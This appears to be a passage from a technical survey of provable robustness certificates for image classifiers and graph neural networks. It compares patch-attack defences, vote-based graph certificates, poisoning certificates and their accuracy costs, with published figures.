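| HiCert, τ = 0.6 | 80.0% | 30.9% | 57.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At $\tau=0.8$, HiCert certifies almost every image that the classifier gets right, but nearly half of those images raise an alarm with no attacker present. This can be worthwhile where a missed attack is much worse than a manual check, but a system that has to run mostly unattended would do better with a low threshold or the plain rule. The gain also depends on the classifier. At the same threshold, HiCert added 12.7 percentage points of certified accuracy with the masked autoencoder and 5.2 with an ordinary vision transformer.

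HiCert also protects images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. *PatchCensor* and *ViP* guarantee an alarm only if the patch changes the label. If the classifier already misclassifies a warning sign, an attacker can keep the wrong label and use a patch to suppress the alarm that the clean image would have raised. HiCert's guarantee covers every wrong label, whether or not the patch changed it. At $\tau=0.8$, it certified about two thirds of the misclassified ImageNet images, and all the certified ones raise an alarm even when clean. The plain rule can certify almost no misclassified images because it requires the correct label under every mask.

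### Do images without a certificate really fall to a patch?

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images from each of three datasets with patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels. Each attack used the classifier's gradients, with 80 random starts and 150 steps per start. The defence succeeded on an image only if it raised an alarm for every harmful version the attack produced.

On ImageNet, the success rates were close to the shares of images certified. With a 32-pixel patch, the attack broke the plain rule on almost every image that got a wrong label under some mask, so the missing certificates mostly reflected real weaknesses. At one of the tested patch sizes, HiCert with $\tau=0.8$ withstood the attack on 94% of images, while the plain rule withstood it on 67.2%.

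The results differed for traffic signs. The plain rule certified 74.3% of signs against a 32-pixel patch, but across the three patch sizes the attack succeeded on only 6.8% to 18.8% of signs. Many uncertified signs therefore withstood this attack. A stronger attack might still succeed on some of them, because this one targeted the classifier without accounting for the alarm rule. For any given patch size, the share of images on which no attack can succeed lies between the certified share and the share that withstood the tested attack.

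### When the input may already carry a patch

All these certificates start from a clean test image with a known label, but a user has only the image that arrives, which may already carry a patch. If the detector raises no alert, the user cannot conclude that the label is right, because the clean original might never have qualified for a certificate. The absence of an alert does show that the mask that covers the patch, if there is one, gives the same label as the whole image. The classifier would therefore give the returned label to the clean original with that region hidden, though that label could still be wrong.

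Yatsura and colleagues proposed a stronger certificate in 2023, in work on image segmentation. Changing the same square again undoes a patch attack, so the clean original $x$ is one of the images that a single patch can produce from the received image $\hat x$. Call this set $A(\hat x)$, and let $g$ be the defended model. If

$$g(z)=g(\hat x)\quad\text{for every } z\in A(\hat x)$$

then $g(x)=g(\hat x)$, so the label is the one the system would have given to the clean original.

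Column voting can supply this certificate because its test needs only the votes on the received image. But if a patch touches $\Delta$ columns, the attack may already have reduced the winning class's lead by up to $2\Delta$, and the remaining lead must still exceed $2\Delta$. The clean image therefore needs a lead of more than $4\Delta$ to guarantee a certificate for every attacked version. For a 32-pixel patch and columns 19 pixels wide, the lead must exceed 200 votes out of 224.

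*MRCert* calls an image "round-trip certified" if the clean image and all its attacked versions receive certificates. On ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, column voting certified 41.2% of clean images in the usual sense, but only 12.1% were round-trip certified.

### Why double masking fails on an attacked image

Double masking has higher clean accuracy than column voting, so it would be the natural method to use at deployment. Without a true label, its test has to use the model's own prediction. The received image passes if

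$$f(\hat x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=f(\hat x)\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

*MRCert* proves that this test rejects every attacked version of a certified image if the patch has changed the classifier's prediction. Suppose the clean image $x$ passes and a patch produces $x'$ with $f(x')\ne f(x)$. Some mask $m$ hides the patch, so

$$f(x'\odot m)=f(x\odot m)=f(x)\ne f(x')$$

The pairs of masks include $m$ with itself, so $x'$ fails the test. The defence may still return the right label for $x'$, but it cannot certify that label. The test can certify only images on which the attack has had no effect.

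Comparing only the masked copies with each other, and ignoring the prediction for the unmasked image, would hardly help. The proof as stated would no longer apply, but a patch that changes the label of even one masked copy would still break the agreement. Using more masks everywhere does not help either. Double masking built for two patches protects the clean image against two patches, but its test still requires the same agreement, which the attacked image lacks.

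### Separate tests for clean and patched inputs

*MRCert* solves the problem by using different tests for inputs that look clean and inputs that look patched. It chooses the label in steps:

- If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image, it returns that label and treats the input as clean.
- Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. If it finds one, it returns that label and treats the input as carrying one patch.
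- If that fails, it looks for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, as might happen with two patches.
- If nothing works, it returns the original prediction.

An input that looks clean receives a certificate if the predicted label under every combination of three masks matches that of the unmasked image. An input that looks patched receives one if there is a mask under which the predicted label stays the same when any three further masks are added. *MRCert* gives no certificates in the last two steps.

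The test for patched inputs works because $m_1$ can hide the existing patch while the other masks deal with a possible second one. Let $z$ be any image that differs from the received image in one square, and let $m_2$ be a mask that hides this square. Under $m_1$ and $m_2$, $z$ is identical to the received image, so its label is $L$ and stays $L$ under any two further masks. The defence might choose a different mask or pair of masks for $z$, but only if the resulting label stays the same when any two more masks are added. Adding $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives $L$, so the label it returns must be $L$. The defence never reaches its last step, because $m_1$ and $m_2$ meet the condition in the step before it. The clean original is one of the possible images $z$, so the defence would have returned $L$ for it too.

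A clean image is round-trip certified if every combination of four masks leaves its label unchanged. The table compares the methods on clean ImageNet images. PatchCURE, the faster form of double masking, uses the same network as *MRCert*.

| Method | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column voting | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
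| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| *MRCert* | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Column voting | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| *MRCert* | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

*MRCert* improves on column voting mainly in clean accuracy. Its advantage in round-trip certificates shrinks as the patch grows. On CIFAR-10 with a 32-pixel patch, *MRCert* reached 28.2% and column voting 28.6%.

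*MRCert* was also tested on 500 ImageNet images after a real attack with 16-pixel patches, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 14.6%. Among the images that fooled the network, *MRCert* returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. The 35.1% is below the round-trip figure of 38.7% because it excludes images on which the attack failed, which tend to be the easiest to certify. Over all 500 attacked images, the certified share was 44.2%. The attack did not target *MRCert*'s way of choosing labels, so the 38.7% is a better guide to the worst case.

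Allowing for a second patch lowers accuracy. On the same attacked images, *MRCert* returned the correct label, with or without a certificate, for 62.4%, compared with 67.6% for PatchCURE. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 49.0% for MRCert and 62.2% for PatchCURE.

The method also needs many more masked predictions. With 36 masks, checking all combinations of up to three takes 7,806 predictions and checking up to four takes 66,711, compared with 666 for double masking. *MRCert* reduces the work by applying the masks inside the network, as PatchCURE does. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

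The guarantee assumes that each incoming image is either clean or differs from a clean image by one patch of at most the stated size. It does not cover images to which an attacker has already added two patches or one larger patch, and a user cannot tell from the received image alone whether the assumption holds.

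## Voting over pieces of a graph and certificates against tampered training data, 2024 to 2026

Most graph certificates that work with any network rely on random noise, so they have to sample. From 2024, researchers instead split the graph's edges into fixed groups, classified the graph once with each group, and counted the votes, much like column voting for images. The method also works against tampered training data if a separate model is trained on each group. However, many graphs have few edges and few labels, so each group may contain too little to learn from.

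### One edge, one subgraph, one vote

Xia and colleagues published GNNCert in 2024 for graph classification. It assigns edges to subgraphs with a hash function such as MD5, which turns a piece of text into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same text. For an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the method joins the two node numbers, smaller one first, and computes

$$i(u,v)=\big(\mathrm{hash}(u\,\|\,v)\bmod T\big)+1$$

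Each edge goes into one of $T$ subgraphs. Every subgraph keeps all the nodes and their features, but only the edges assigned to it. An ordinary graph neural network classifies each subgraph, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction.

The assignment depends only on the two node numbers, so adding or deleting an edge cannot move any other edge. It changes one subgraph and at most one vote. Each changed edge can therefore shrink the winner's lead by at most two votes, and the vote-margin argument from patch defences applies. If the winning label $A$ has $c_A$ votes on the clean graph and the runner-up $B$ has $c_B$, the prediction is safe against $m$ changed edges if

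$$m\le\left\lfloor\frac{c_A-c_B-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is 1 if $B$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With 24 votes against 6, for example, the certificate covers nine changed edges, or eight if $B$ wins ties. A patch reaches only neighbouring columns, whereas an attacker who knows the hash can pick edges in any subgraphs. The certified radius can never exceed $T/2$.

The defender counts every vote, so the certificate avoids the small chance of sampling error that comes with smoothing. Counting is also faster than sampling. In *AGNNCert*, Li and Wang (2025) compared their voting method with the sampling certificate of Lai and colleagues for injected nodes. Certification took 7 seconds instead of 1,658 on Cora-ML, and 45 seconds instead of almost 17 hours on PubMed.

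### Changing nodes and features as well as edges

To protect against changed features, GNNCert also divides the nodes into groups and keeps the features of only one group in each subgraph. Every combination of an edge group and a feature group gives one subgraph, so 30 groups of each kind give 900 subgraphs, and a single changed edge can alter 30 votes. Each subgraph lacks the features of about 97% of the nodes, which makes it harder to classify.

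AGNNCert needs only one division, because a node without edges cannot send messages. If an attacker rewrites the features of a node with five edges, those features can reach other nodes in at most five subgraphs. The same limit applies to a node the attacker adds or removes. Changing a node with hundreds of edges could still alter hundreds of votes, so Li and Wang also propose a division by nodes. They split each edge into two one-way edges and assign each one to a subgraph by the number of the sending node. All the messages a node sends then travel within one subgraph, so the attacker can alter only one vote per node, however many edges that node has.

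Under this division, changing the edge between $u$ and $v$ can affect two subgraphs, one for each direction. Unless both nodes belong to the same subgraph, $v$ sends no messages in the subgraph that contains the edge from $u$ to $v$, so the change can affect only $v$'s prediction there. A changed edge therefore still alters at most one vote for any single target node.

On PROTEINS, a graph-classification dataset, AGNNCert covered up to 15 changes to edges and features, and GNNCert up to 7. In node classification, Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% against 200 changes to edges, nodes and features combined. With a graph convolutional network (GCN), the vote lowered clean accuracy by at most five percentage points. Certifying against 200 changes requires at least 400 subgraphs, so this result must come from a finer division than the paper's default settings of 30 and 300 subgraphs.

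In node classification, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes the target node's own features. The proof shows only that a manipulated node without edges cannot influence *other* nodes. The target's features appear in every subgraph, so changing them could change all the votes at once. Li and Wang give an example of such an attack, in which fake users edit their own profiles to avoid detection.

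### Certifying an explanation

Some tools explain a graph network's prediction by listing the $k$ edges that mattered most, such as the bonds responsible for a molecule's predicted property. An attacker can alter this list without changing the prediction. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, present XGNNCert, which guarantees that at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ edges stay on the list.

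An ordinary division works badly here because each edge appears in only one subgraph and can never receive more than one vote. XGNNCert therefore adds edges that may not exist in the graph. Subgraph $i$ contains the real edges of group $i$ and every *possible* edge from about 30% of the other groups. If the attacker adds or deletes an edge in one of those other groups, subgraph $i$ stays the same because it includes that edge either way. Each change still affects only one subgraph, the one with the real edges of that group.

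Each subgraph that gives the winning label votes for the edges that the explanation tool ranks near the top in that subgraph. Fewer than $\lambda$ of the original edges can remain on the list only if at least $k-\lambda+1$ rival edges overtake the original edge ranked $\lambda$-th. One altered subgraph can take a vote from that edge and add one to each of several rivals. Apart from ties, the guarantee holds against $M$ changes if that edge leads the rival ranked $(k-\lambda+1)$-th by more than $2M$ votes and the predicted label also withstands the same changes.

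On synthetic graphs in which a house-shaped pattern determines the label, the ordinary division found 5.3% of the true explanatory edges. Adding the extra edges raised this to 72.5%, close to the undefended tool's 74.0%. At least two of the five true edges stayed on the list against an average of 6.2 changed edges. The attacker in this model is not allowed to delete the explanatory edges.

Across five datasets, a published attack that changes two edges outside the explanation replaced at most 7.4% of XGNNCert's explanatory edges, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence without a certificate.

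### One model for each part of the training data

The certificates above assume the attacker acts after training. Levine and Feizi's *deep partition aggregation* (2021) uses a similar vote against poisoning. A hash divides the training examples into $k$ parts, and the defender trains a separate classifier on each part. One tampered example can change only one classifier, so the allowed number of tampered examples is again half the lead in votes. Training must be deterministic, or a classifier could change even when its data did not. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts of 50 images each gave 50% certified accuracy against 392 flipped labels.

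*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to graphs. Its method, PGNNCert, divides the training graphs in the same two ways as AGNNCert and trains one network per subgraph number. In node classification under the division by nodes, an edge change can alter twice as many votes as in AGNNCert, because each direction of the edge belongs to the training data of a different network and both networks may change.

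The largest possible radius is 25 for node classification, with the default 50 parts, and 30 for graph classification, with the default 60. On Cora-ML, with 60 parts, PGNNCert certified 58.8% of nodes against 25 changes, with 67.5% clean accuracy. Accuracy was 66.1% after a published poisoning attack changed 40 edges and nodes. On PROTEINS, certified accuracy fell from 74.4% without an attack to 51.8% at five changed edges and 26.0% at ten. An earlier method that trains its classifiers on random samples of whole graphs certified 20.5% at five and 0% at ten.

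PGNNCert is also meant to cover changed features, but Gosch and colleagues point out in their 2026 study of poisoning that this works only for graph classification. In node classification every part contains every node, so changing the features of one labelled node could affect all the networks.

### Certificates that follow the training process

Voting certifies a collection of models, whereas a white-box certificate for poisoning requires determining how tampered data would change one particular model. This means solving one optimisation problem inside another, because the attacker chooses the data and training then finds the parameters that fit them best. For an ordinary neural network, no simple formula describes the result of training.

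Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that the network is extremely wide. As the number of neurons per layer grows towards infinity, training with a suitable loss gives the same result as training a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the score of a test node $t$ becomes

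$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes, whose labels are $y_i$. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a fixed limit. The *neural tangent kernel* $Q_{ti}$ measures how similarly the network's outputs for nodes $t$ and $i$ respond to small changes in its parameters. The kernel depends on the architecture, the edges and the features.

Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a short list of conditions describes its solutions exactly. The QPCert certificate replaces the inner training problem with these conditions. Some of them are either-or choices, such as whether a weight is at its limit, and these become binary variables. A solver then looks for the poisoned data that push $f(t)$ furthest towards the other class. If $f(t)$ cannot change sign, the prediction is safe.

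Changed features affect the score only through the kernel. QPCert computes lower and upper limits for each kernel entry and lets the entries vary independently within those limits. This keeps the problem linear, but it allows combinations that no actual features could produce, so the certificate is incomplete.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, give an exact certificate against flipped labels. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so flipping them does not change it. The unknown labels are multiplied by other variables, but since each label is either $+1$ or $-1$, linear constraints can represent these products exactly. Their method, LabelCert, also has a collective version, because the same poisoned training set must be used for all test nodes. The collective version shows that a single flipped label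 in the Karate Club graph, a small social network, can halve a graph convolutional network's accuracy. On every dataset, most architectures also had a range of medium budgets where extra flips did little further damage.

The wide-network assumption matters for both certificates. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ neurons, the difference from the support vector machine shrinks roughly in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt h$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $h$ grows. This decrease is slow, since going from 1,000 neurons to a million reduces the ratio from 0.22 to 0.014, and the constant in front of it depends on the network. All the results for QPCert use the support vector machine itself, so they describe infinitely wide networks, not networks of the size people normally train.

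Computation is another limit. QPCert needs two binary variables per labelled node, and its main experiments used 10 labelled nodes per class on two-class graphs. According to the 2026 study, LabelCert can handle at most 100 to 200 training labels.

The QPCert experiments also compared graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which sees each node's features but ignores edges. When the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the MLP. When the attacker could change only unlabelled nodes, the MLP was immune because it never trains on them, but nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy for small and medium changes. Edges therefore help against this kind of poisoning, although the differences may partly reflect how tight the certificate is for each architecture.

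### When each part contains too little

Partitioning does not have these limits on width and labels, but it needs plenty of training data. Gosch and colleagues show that if 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML, a typical graph, have training labels, dividing these among 281 parts leaves about four labels per part for seven classes. Even with that many parts, the radius cannot exceed 140 flipped labels. In their main experiments with 30% of the labels, splitting them into 80 parts lowered accuracy to nearly 40%, compared with 78.8% for a single graph convolutional network.

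Edges run out even sooner. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so splitting them into 50 parts leaves about 160 per part to connect 2,810 nodes. With more than 50 parts, the subgraphs have almost no connections. Without any remedy, the vote is less accurate than an MLP from about 30 parts onwards.

Their method, self-training graph partition aggregation (ST-GPA), fills each part with labels and edges that it generates itself. To add labels, it first spreads the few real ones along the edges of the graph:

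$$S^{\text{new}}=\alpha\tilde A S+(1-\alpha)Y$$

Here $S$ holds each node's score for each class, $Y$ holds the real labels in this part, and $\tilde A$ holds the normalised edges. Each round combines the scores of a node's neighbours, with weight $\alpha=0.9$, with the node's own real label if it has one. The method then gives the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class a pseudo-label, trains a graph network on the enlarged set, and adds that network's 50 most confident predictions per class. This order works best because spreading labels requires no training and a network trained on about ten labels predicts poorly.

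To add edges, the method trains a network on one part's few real edges and all the labels. It then links pairs of nodes that the network most confidently places in the same class, and trains a second network on the enlarged graph. In most experiments it added up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has. The added edges mainly let information pass between nodes of the same class, so they do not need to match real ones.

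Neither step weakens the proof, because each part generates its additions using only its own share of whatever the attacker can change. A flipped label or false edge therefore still affects only one model. The hash must also not depend on anything the attacker can change, so Gosch and colleagues compute it from node features, which are fixed for their attacker.

With these additions, clean accuracy rose to around 80% in the label-flipping tests, 76% in the tests with changed edges, and 67% when both were under attack. The method works with any graph network. For NodeFormer, a graph transformer, with Cora-ML's labels in 40 parts, pseudo-labels raised certified accuracy from 20% to over 70%. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, the vote can be compared with LabelCert:

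| Flipped labels | ST-GPA | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

LabelCert gives an exact certificate for one very wide network, while ST-GPA certifies a vote among many ordinary networks. The vote can therefore have higher certified accuracy even though its certificate is not exact. At 5%, the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

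Both kinds of addition assume that linked nodes tend to share a class. In tests on artificial graphs, they began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and they worked well once that share passed 70%. The share in Cora is 81%. The label certificate also ran on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network with 169,343 nodes, but generating edges was too slow at that size. When the attacker may change both labels and edges, the smaller citation graphs support only about ten parts, and the certificate hardly covers one change.

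It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from a loose certificate. An attack designed for a single graph network had little effect on a vote among 800 models, but it did not account for the division, and no established method exists for attacking such a vote directly.

### What a model that ignores edges already guarantees

An MLP does not use the graph's edges, so its certified accuracy against edge changes equals its clean accuracy at every budget. Gosch and colleagues therefore treat a certificate against edge changes as trivial wherever its certified accuracy is below that of an MLP, and they omit those results from their plots. This baseline does not apply to flipped labels, because an MLP also learns from labels.

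PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes was below the MLP's on every dataset when Gosch and colleagues ran its published code with 60 parts and its own data splits.

AGNNCert's radius of 200 has a similar weakness. If the target node has $d$ edges and there are $T$ subgraphs, at least $T-d$ subgraphs contain none of the target's edges. In these subgraphs, the network can use only the target's own features. AGNNCert uses the same network for every subgraph, so the label is the same in all of them. If $d$ is less than $T/2$, this label has a majority, and the vote always returns the label that the network would give the node without any edges.

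With 400 subgraphs and a node with six edges, at least 394 votes agree. The lead is at least 388, so the certificate automatically covers at least 193 changes. The large radius therefore does not show that the method uses the graph robustly. Even with 30 subgraphs, a node's edges cannot change the result of the vote if it has fewer than 15 of them, and the average node in Cora-ML has 5.6.

A model that ignores edges also withstands the other attacks that AGNNCert covers in node classification, namely adding or deleting nodes and changing the features of nodes other than the one being classified. Lai and colleagues had used such a model as a baseline for their sampling method, but Li and Wang did not include one when they compared AGNNCert with that method.

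The table compares clean accuracies, which cap certified accuracy. The MLP and the first GCN column come from the 2026 study, and the rest come from Li and Wang.

| Graph | MLP | GCN (2026 study) | GCN (Li and Wang) | AGNNCert, divided by edges | AGNNCert, divided by nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 66% | 65% | 67% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 86% | 81% | 82% |

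On Cora-ML and Citeseer, AGNNCert is less accurate than the MLP even without an attack. The two studies used different data splits and training, so differences of a few points mean little. On Citeseer, the MLP also outperformed the ordinary graph convolutional network in the same study, so a certificate for that network would be of little use there.

AGNNCert looks better on PubMed, but nodes there have only 4.5 edges on average, so nearly all of the votes also depend only on the node's own features. The 81% suggests that a model without access to edges at test time can do much better than 73.1%. The MLP in the 2026 study had only eight hidden neurons, and a stronger one would be a harder baseline to beat.

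The problem is less severe in denser graphs. Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products, has about 50 edges per node, and Li and Wang divided it into 80 subgraphs for their timing and accuracy tests. For products with more than 40 edges, the vote can depend on the graph. In graph classification, the problem also depends on the number of edges. Certifying 25 edge changes requires at least 50 subgraphs. A typical molecule in the AIDS dataset has only 16 edges, so at least 34 of the 50 subgraphs contain no edges and produce identical votes. Graphs in the protein dataset DD have over 700 edges on average, enough to put several in every subgraph.

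The comparison also casts doubt on some earlier results from random noise. *AuditVotes* reported results for deletion-only noise on the same three graphs, and its certified accuracies against 20 deletions are all well below the MLP's accuracy in the 2026 study, although the training conditions differ here too.

ST-GPA is more accurate than the MLP against edge changes, but the MLP may be too weak a baseline. With 800 parts, each model uses only about ten real edges from Cora-ML and many synthetic ones. A defender could generate synthetic edges from features and labels alone, and the resulting model would withstand any number of edge changes. Gosch and colleagues do not compare their method with this stronger alternative, so their results do not show how much the few real edges in each part contribute.

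## What a larger certified radius costs in accuracy and computation

Most of the certificates above hold only if the base classifier still answers correctly when much of the input is noisy, hidden or missing. To cover a larger attack, the defender has to hide or scramble more of what the attacker could have changed, which also removes useful information. The classifier then makes more mistakes, which lowers clean accuracy and shrinks the lead in votes that the proof needs. Certificates computed from a network's weights instead require training that keeps the network's output from changing quickly, which has much the same effect.

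Part of the loss depends on the method, and part is unavoidable. A patch that covers both digits can turn a 30 speed limit sign into a 50 sign, so a classifier that labels both signs correctly cannot be certified on either one against that patch.

### The setting that controls the trade-off

Each family of methods has one main setting that exchanges accuracy for radius.

| Method | Setting | Change that covers a larger attack | What the classifier loses |
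|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation σ | Raise it | Detail in every image |
| Edge noise | Deletion and addition rates | Raise them | Real edges, among more false ones |
| Column voting | Column width | Narrow the columns | Most of the image in each vote |
| Double masking | Mask size | Enlarge the masks | Whatever lies under two masks |
| Voting over subgraphs | Number of subgraphs | Use more | Edges in each subgraph |
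| Training on a bound | Radius used in training | Raise it | Ability to separate similar inputs |

### Reading a curve of certified accuracy

A plot of certified accuracy against radius starts at or near the clean accuracy and never rises. Its slope shows how quickly test inputs lose certification as the radius grows, and a sudden drop usually reflects a limit built into the method. The next table gives two such curves for deleted edges on Cora-ML, from experiments by Lai and colleagues on *AuditVotes*. One method, GNNCert, splits the edges into 20 subgraphs. The other uses deletion-only noise at a rate of 0.8, with 10,000 samples.

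| Deleted edges | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNCert | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.3% | 65.1% | 5.7% |
| Deletion noise | 78.1% | 71.3% | 65.1% | 59.6% | 54.9% |

The curves cross, so neither method is better at every radius. GNNCert's curve is almost flat up to seven edges and then drops sharply, because ten changes can turn even a unanimous vote of 20 into a tie. The 5.7% that remain certified are probably nodes whose class wins ties. The noise curve starts higher and falls sooner, but is still at 48.8% after 20 deletions. GNNCert's figures also hold for added edges. Inference took 0.019 seconds with GNNCert and 21 seconds with noise.

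Papers often run a method at several noise levels and report the best result at each radius. The resulting curve overstates the method's performance because no single model achieves it. For example, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains separate ImageNet models for two radii. Its network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never moves further than its input does, so a certified radius can be computed directly from the top class's lead. The model trained for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2% of images. The model trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4%. A curve that took the best value at each radius would combine 57.0% clean accuracy with 22.4% at radius 1, which neither model achieves.

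The same problem affects patch results. Salman and colleagues list PatchGuard's figures as 32.3%, 26.0% and 19.7% for patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of an image, but these come from three models, one for each patch size. A defender has to choose one setting before knowing the size of the attack, so a fair plot shows a separate curve for each setting, or one curve for a setting chosen on validation data.

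### Patch certificates side by side

The table lists published results for patch attacks. The last column is certified accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that the certificate covers.

| Method | Network | Dataset | Patch | Clean | Certified | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 30.3% | 63% |
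| Column voting | ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.8% | 57.6% | 69% |
| Double masking | Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 90% |
| Column voting | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 32% |
| PatchGuard | Small receptive field | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% | 48% |
| Column voting, width 19 | ViT-B | ImageNet | 2% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 55% |
| Column voting, width 37 | ViT-B | ImageNet | 2% | 73.2% | 38.2% | 52% |
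| ECViT | Vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 53% |
| Double masking | ResNet | ImageNet | 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 65% |
| Double masking | Vision transformer | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 74% |
| *ViP* (detection only) | Masked autoencoder | ImageNet | 2% | 83.7% | 74.6% | 89% |

Only rows with the same dataset and patch size are comparable, and even those differ in network and training. On ImageNet, each successive method improved both clean and certified accuracy, so higher certified accuracy did not require lower clean accuracy. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more of the image. *ViP* has the highest certified accuracy partly because it guarantees only that an attack will be detected.

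On ImageNet, column width barely affects the trade-off, as the two ViT-B rows show. Salman and colleagues saw the same pattern with convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, however, wider columns quickly lowered certified accuracy. The lead in votes required for certification explains part of the difference. Against a 2% patch on ImageNet, widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raises this lead from 45% to 61% of all votes. Against a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10, doubling the width from 4 to 8 pixels raises it from 50% to 75%. Wider columns on ImageNet still increased the time to process 1,024 images from 31.5 to 58.7 seconds, because the transformer had more visible tokens.

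### Cleaning noisy graphs before the vote

For graphs, the most direct way to improve the trade-off is to repair each noisy copy before classifying it. *AuditVotes* gives every pair of nodes a similarity score $I$, which it computes from their features. In each noisy copy with edges $A$, it deletes edges whose score is $\tau$ or lower and adds missing edges whose score is above $\xi$:

$$A'=A\circ(I>\tau)+(A=0)\circ(I>\xi)$$

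Here $\circ$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The noise rates determine the thresholds, since they give the approximate number of false edges the noise has added and real edges it has removed. The best version, SimAug, learns several weightings of the features by predicting edges in the training graph.

The smoothing certificate still holds after cleaning because it applies to any base classifier, and the cleaning step and the graph network together form a new base classifier. The scores depend only on features, which this attacker can't change. Cleaning adds little computation. Training the scores takes less than 20 seconds on Cora-ML, and the method computes them only once for all noisy copies. Total time fell from 9 minutes 46 seconds to 9 minutes 4 seconds because cleaned graphs are sparser.

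The gain is largest for added edges, where the noise had reduced the plain model's accuracy to about chance. With addition noise of 0.2 and deletion noise of 0.6, SimAug raised certified accuracy against 20 added edges from 14.0% to 71.2% on Cora-ML and from 14.7% to 70.9% on Citeseer. On PubMed, the plain method ran out of memory, while the cleaned version reached 80.0% certified accuracy.

The drawback is that the cleaned graph comes largely from the node features. On Cora-ML, 92% of the edges join papers of the same class after cleaning, compared with 85% in the original graph, so cleaning does more than restore that graph. On Citeseer and PubMed, certified accuracy stayed the same from zero to 20 added edges, which suggests that the real edges hardly affected the vote. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the method helps less when features are missing or uninformative. They do not compare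 it with a network that uses only edges predicted from features, the stronger baseline that the tests of ST-GPA also lacked.

On T-Finance, a network of financial transactions, the method also raised certified accuracy against 30 added edges from 15.5% to 86.8%, again the same as the accuracy without an attack. Fraud is usually rare, so a model that labels nearly every account honest could produce a similar result.

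### Discarding uncertain votes

*AuditVotes* also leaves out votes from noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence. On Cora-ML, this filter alone raised certified accuracy against 20 deleted edges from 48.8% to 57.3%. Adding it to SimAug raised the figure from 61.4% to 66.7%. The filter made little difference against added edges.

Lai and colleagues require only that the filter decide from the noisy copy alone for the certificate to remain valid. They then put the winning class's share of the votes that remain after filtering into the usual formula. Their condition is not sufficient, because an attack can also change how many votes remain.

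*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that, in the version of *AuditVotes* that classifies images, the Gaussian proof applies to a label's share of all noisy copies rather than its share of those that pass the confidence filter. If the filter discards nine out of ten copies and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes, the proof applies to only 9%. Using the 90% is safe when the set of inputs that pass the filter is convex, but a confidence filter does not guarantee this in general.

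In tests, the released CIFAR-10 model changed its label inside the claimed radius for 12 of 128 images chosen without looking at its output. At a radius of 0.5, the original calculation certified 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 test set. A sound calculation for the same filtered classifier certified 32.0%, while ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 39.2%, so the filter reduced the accuracy that the method could certify.

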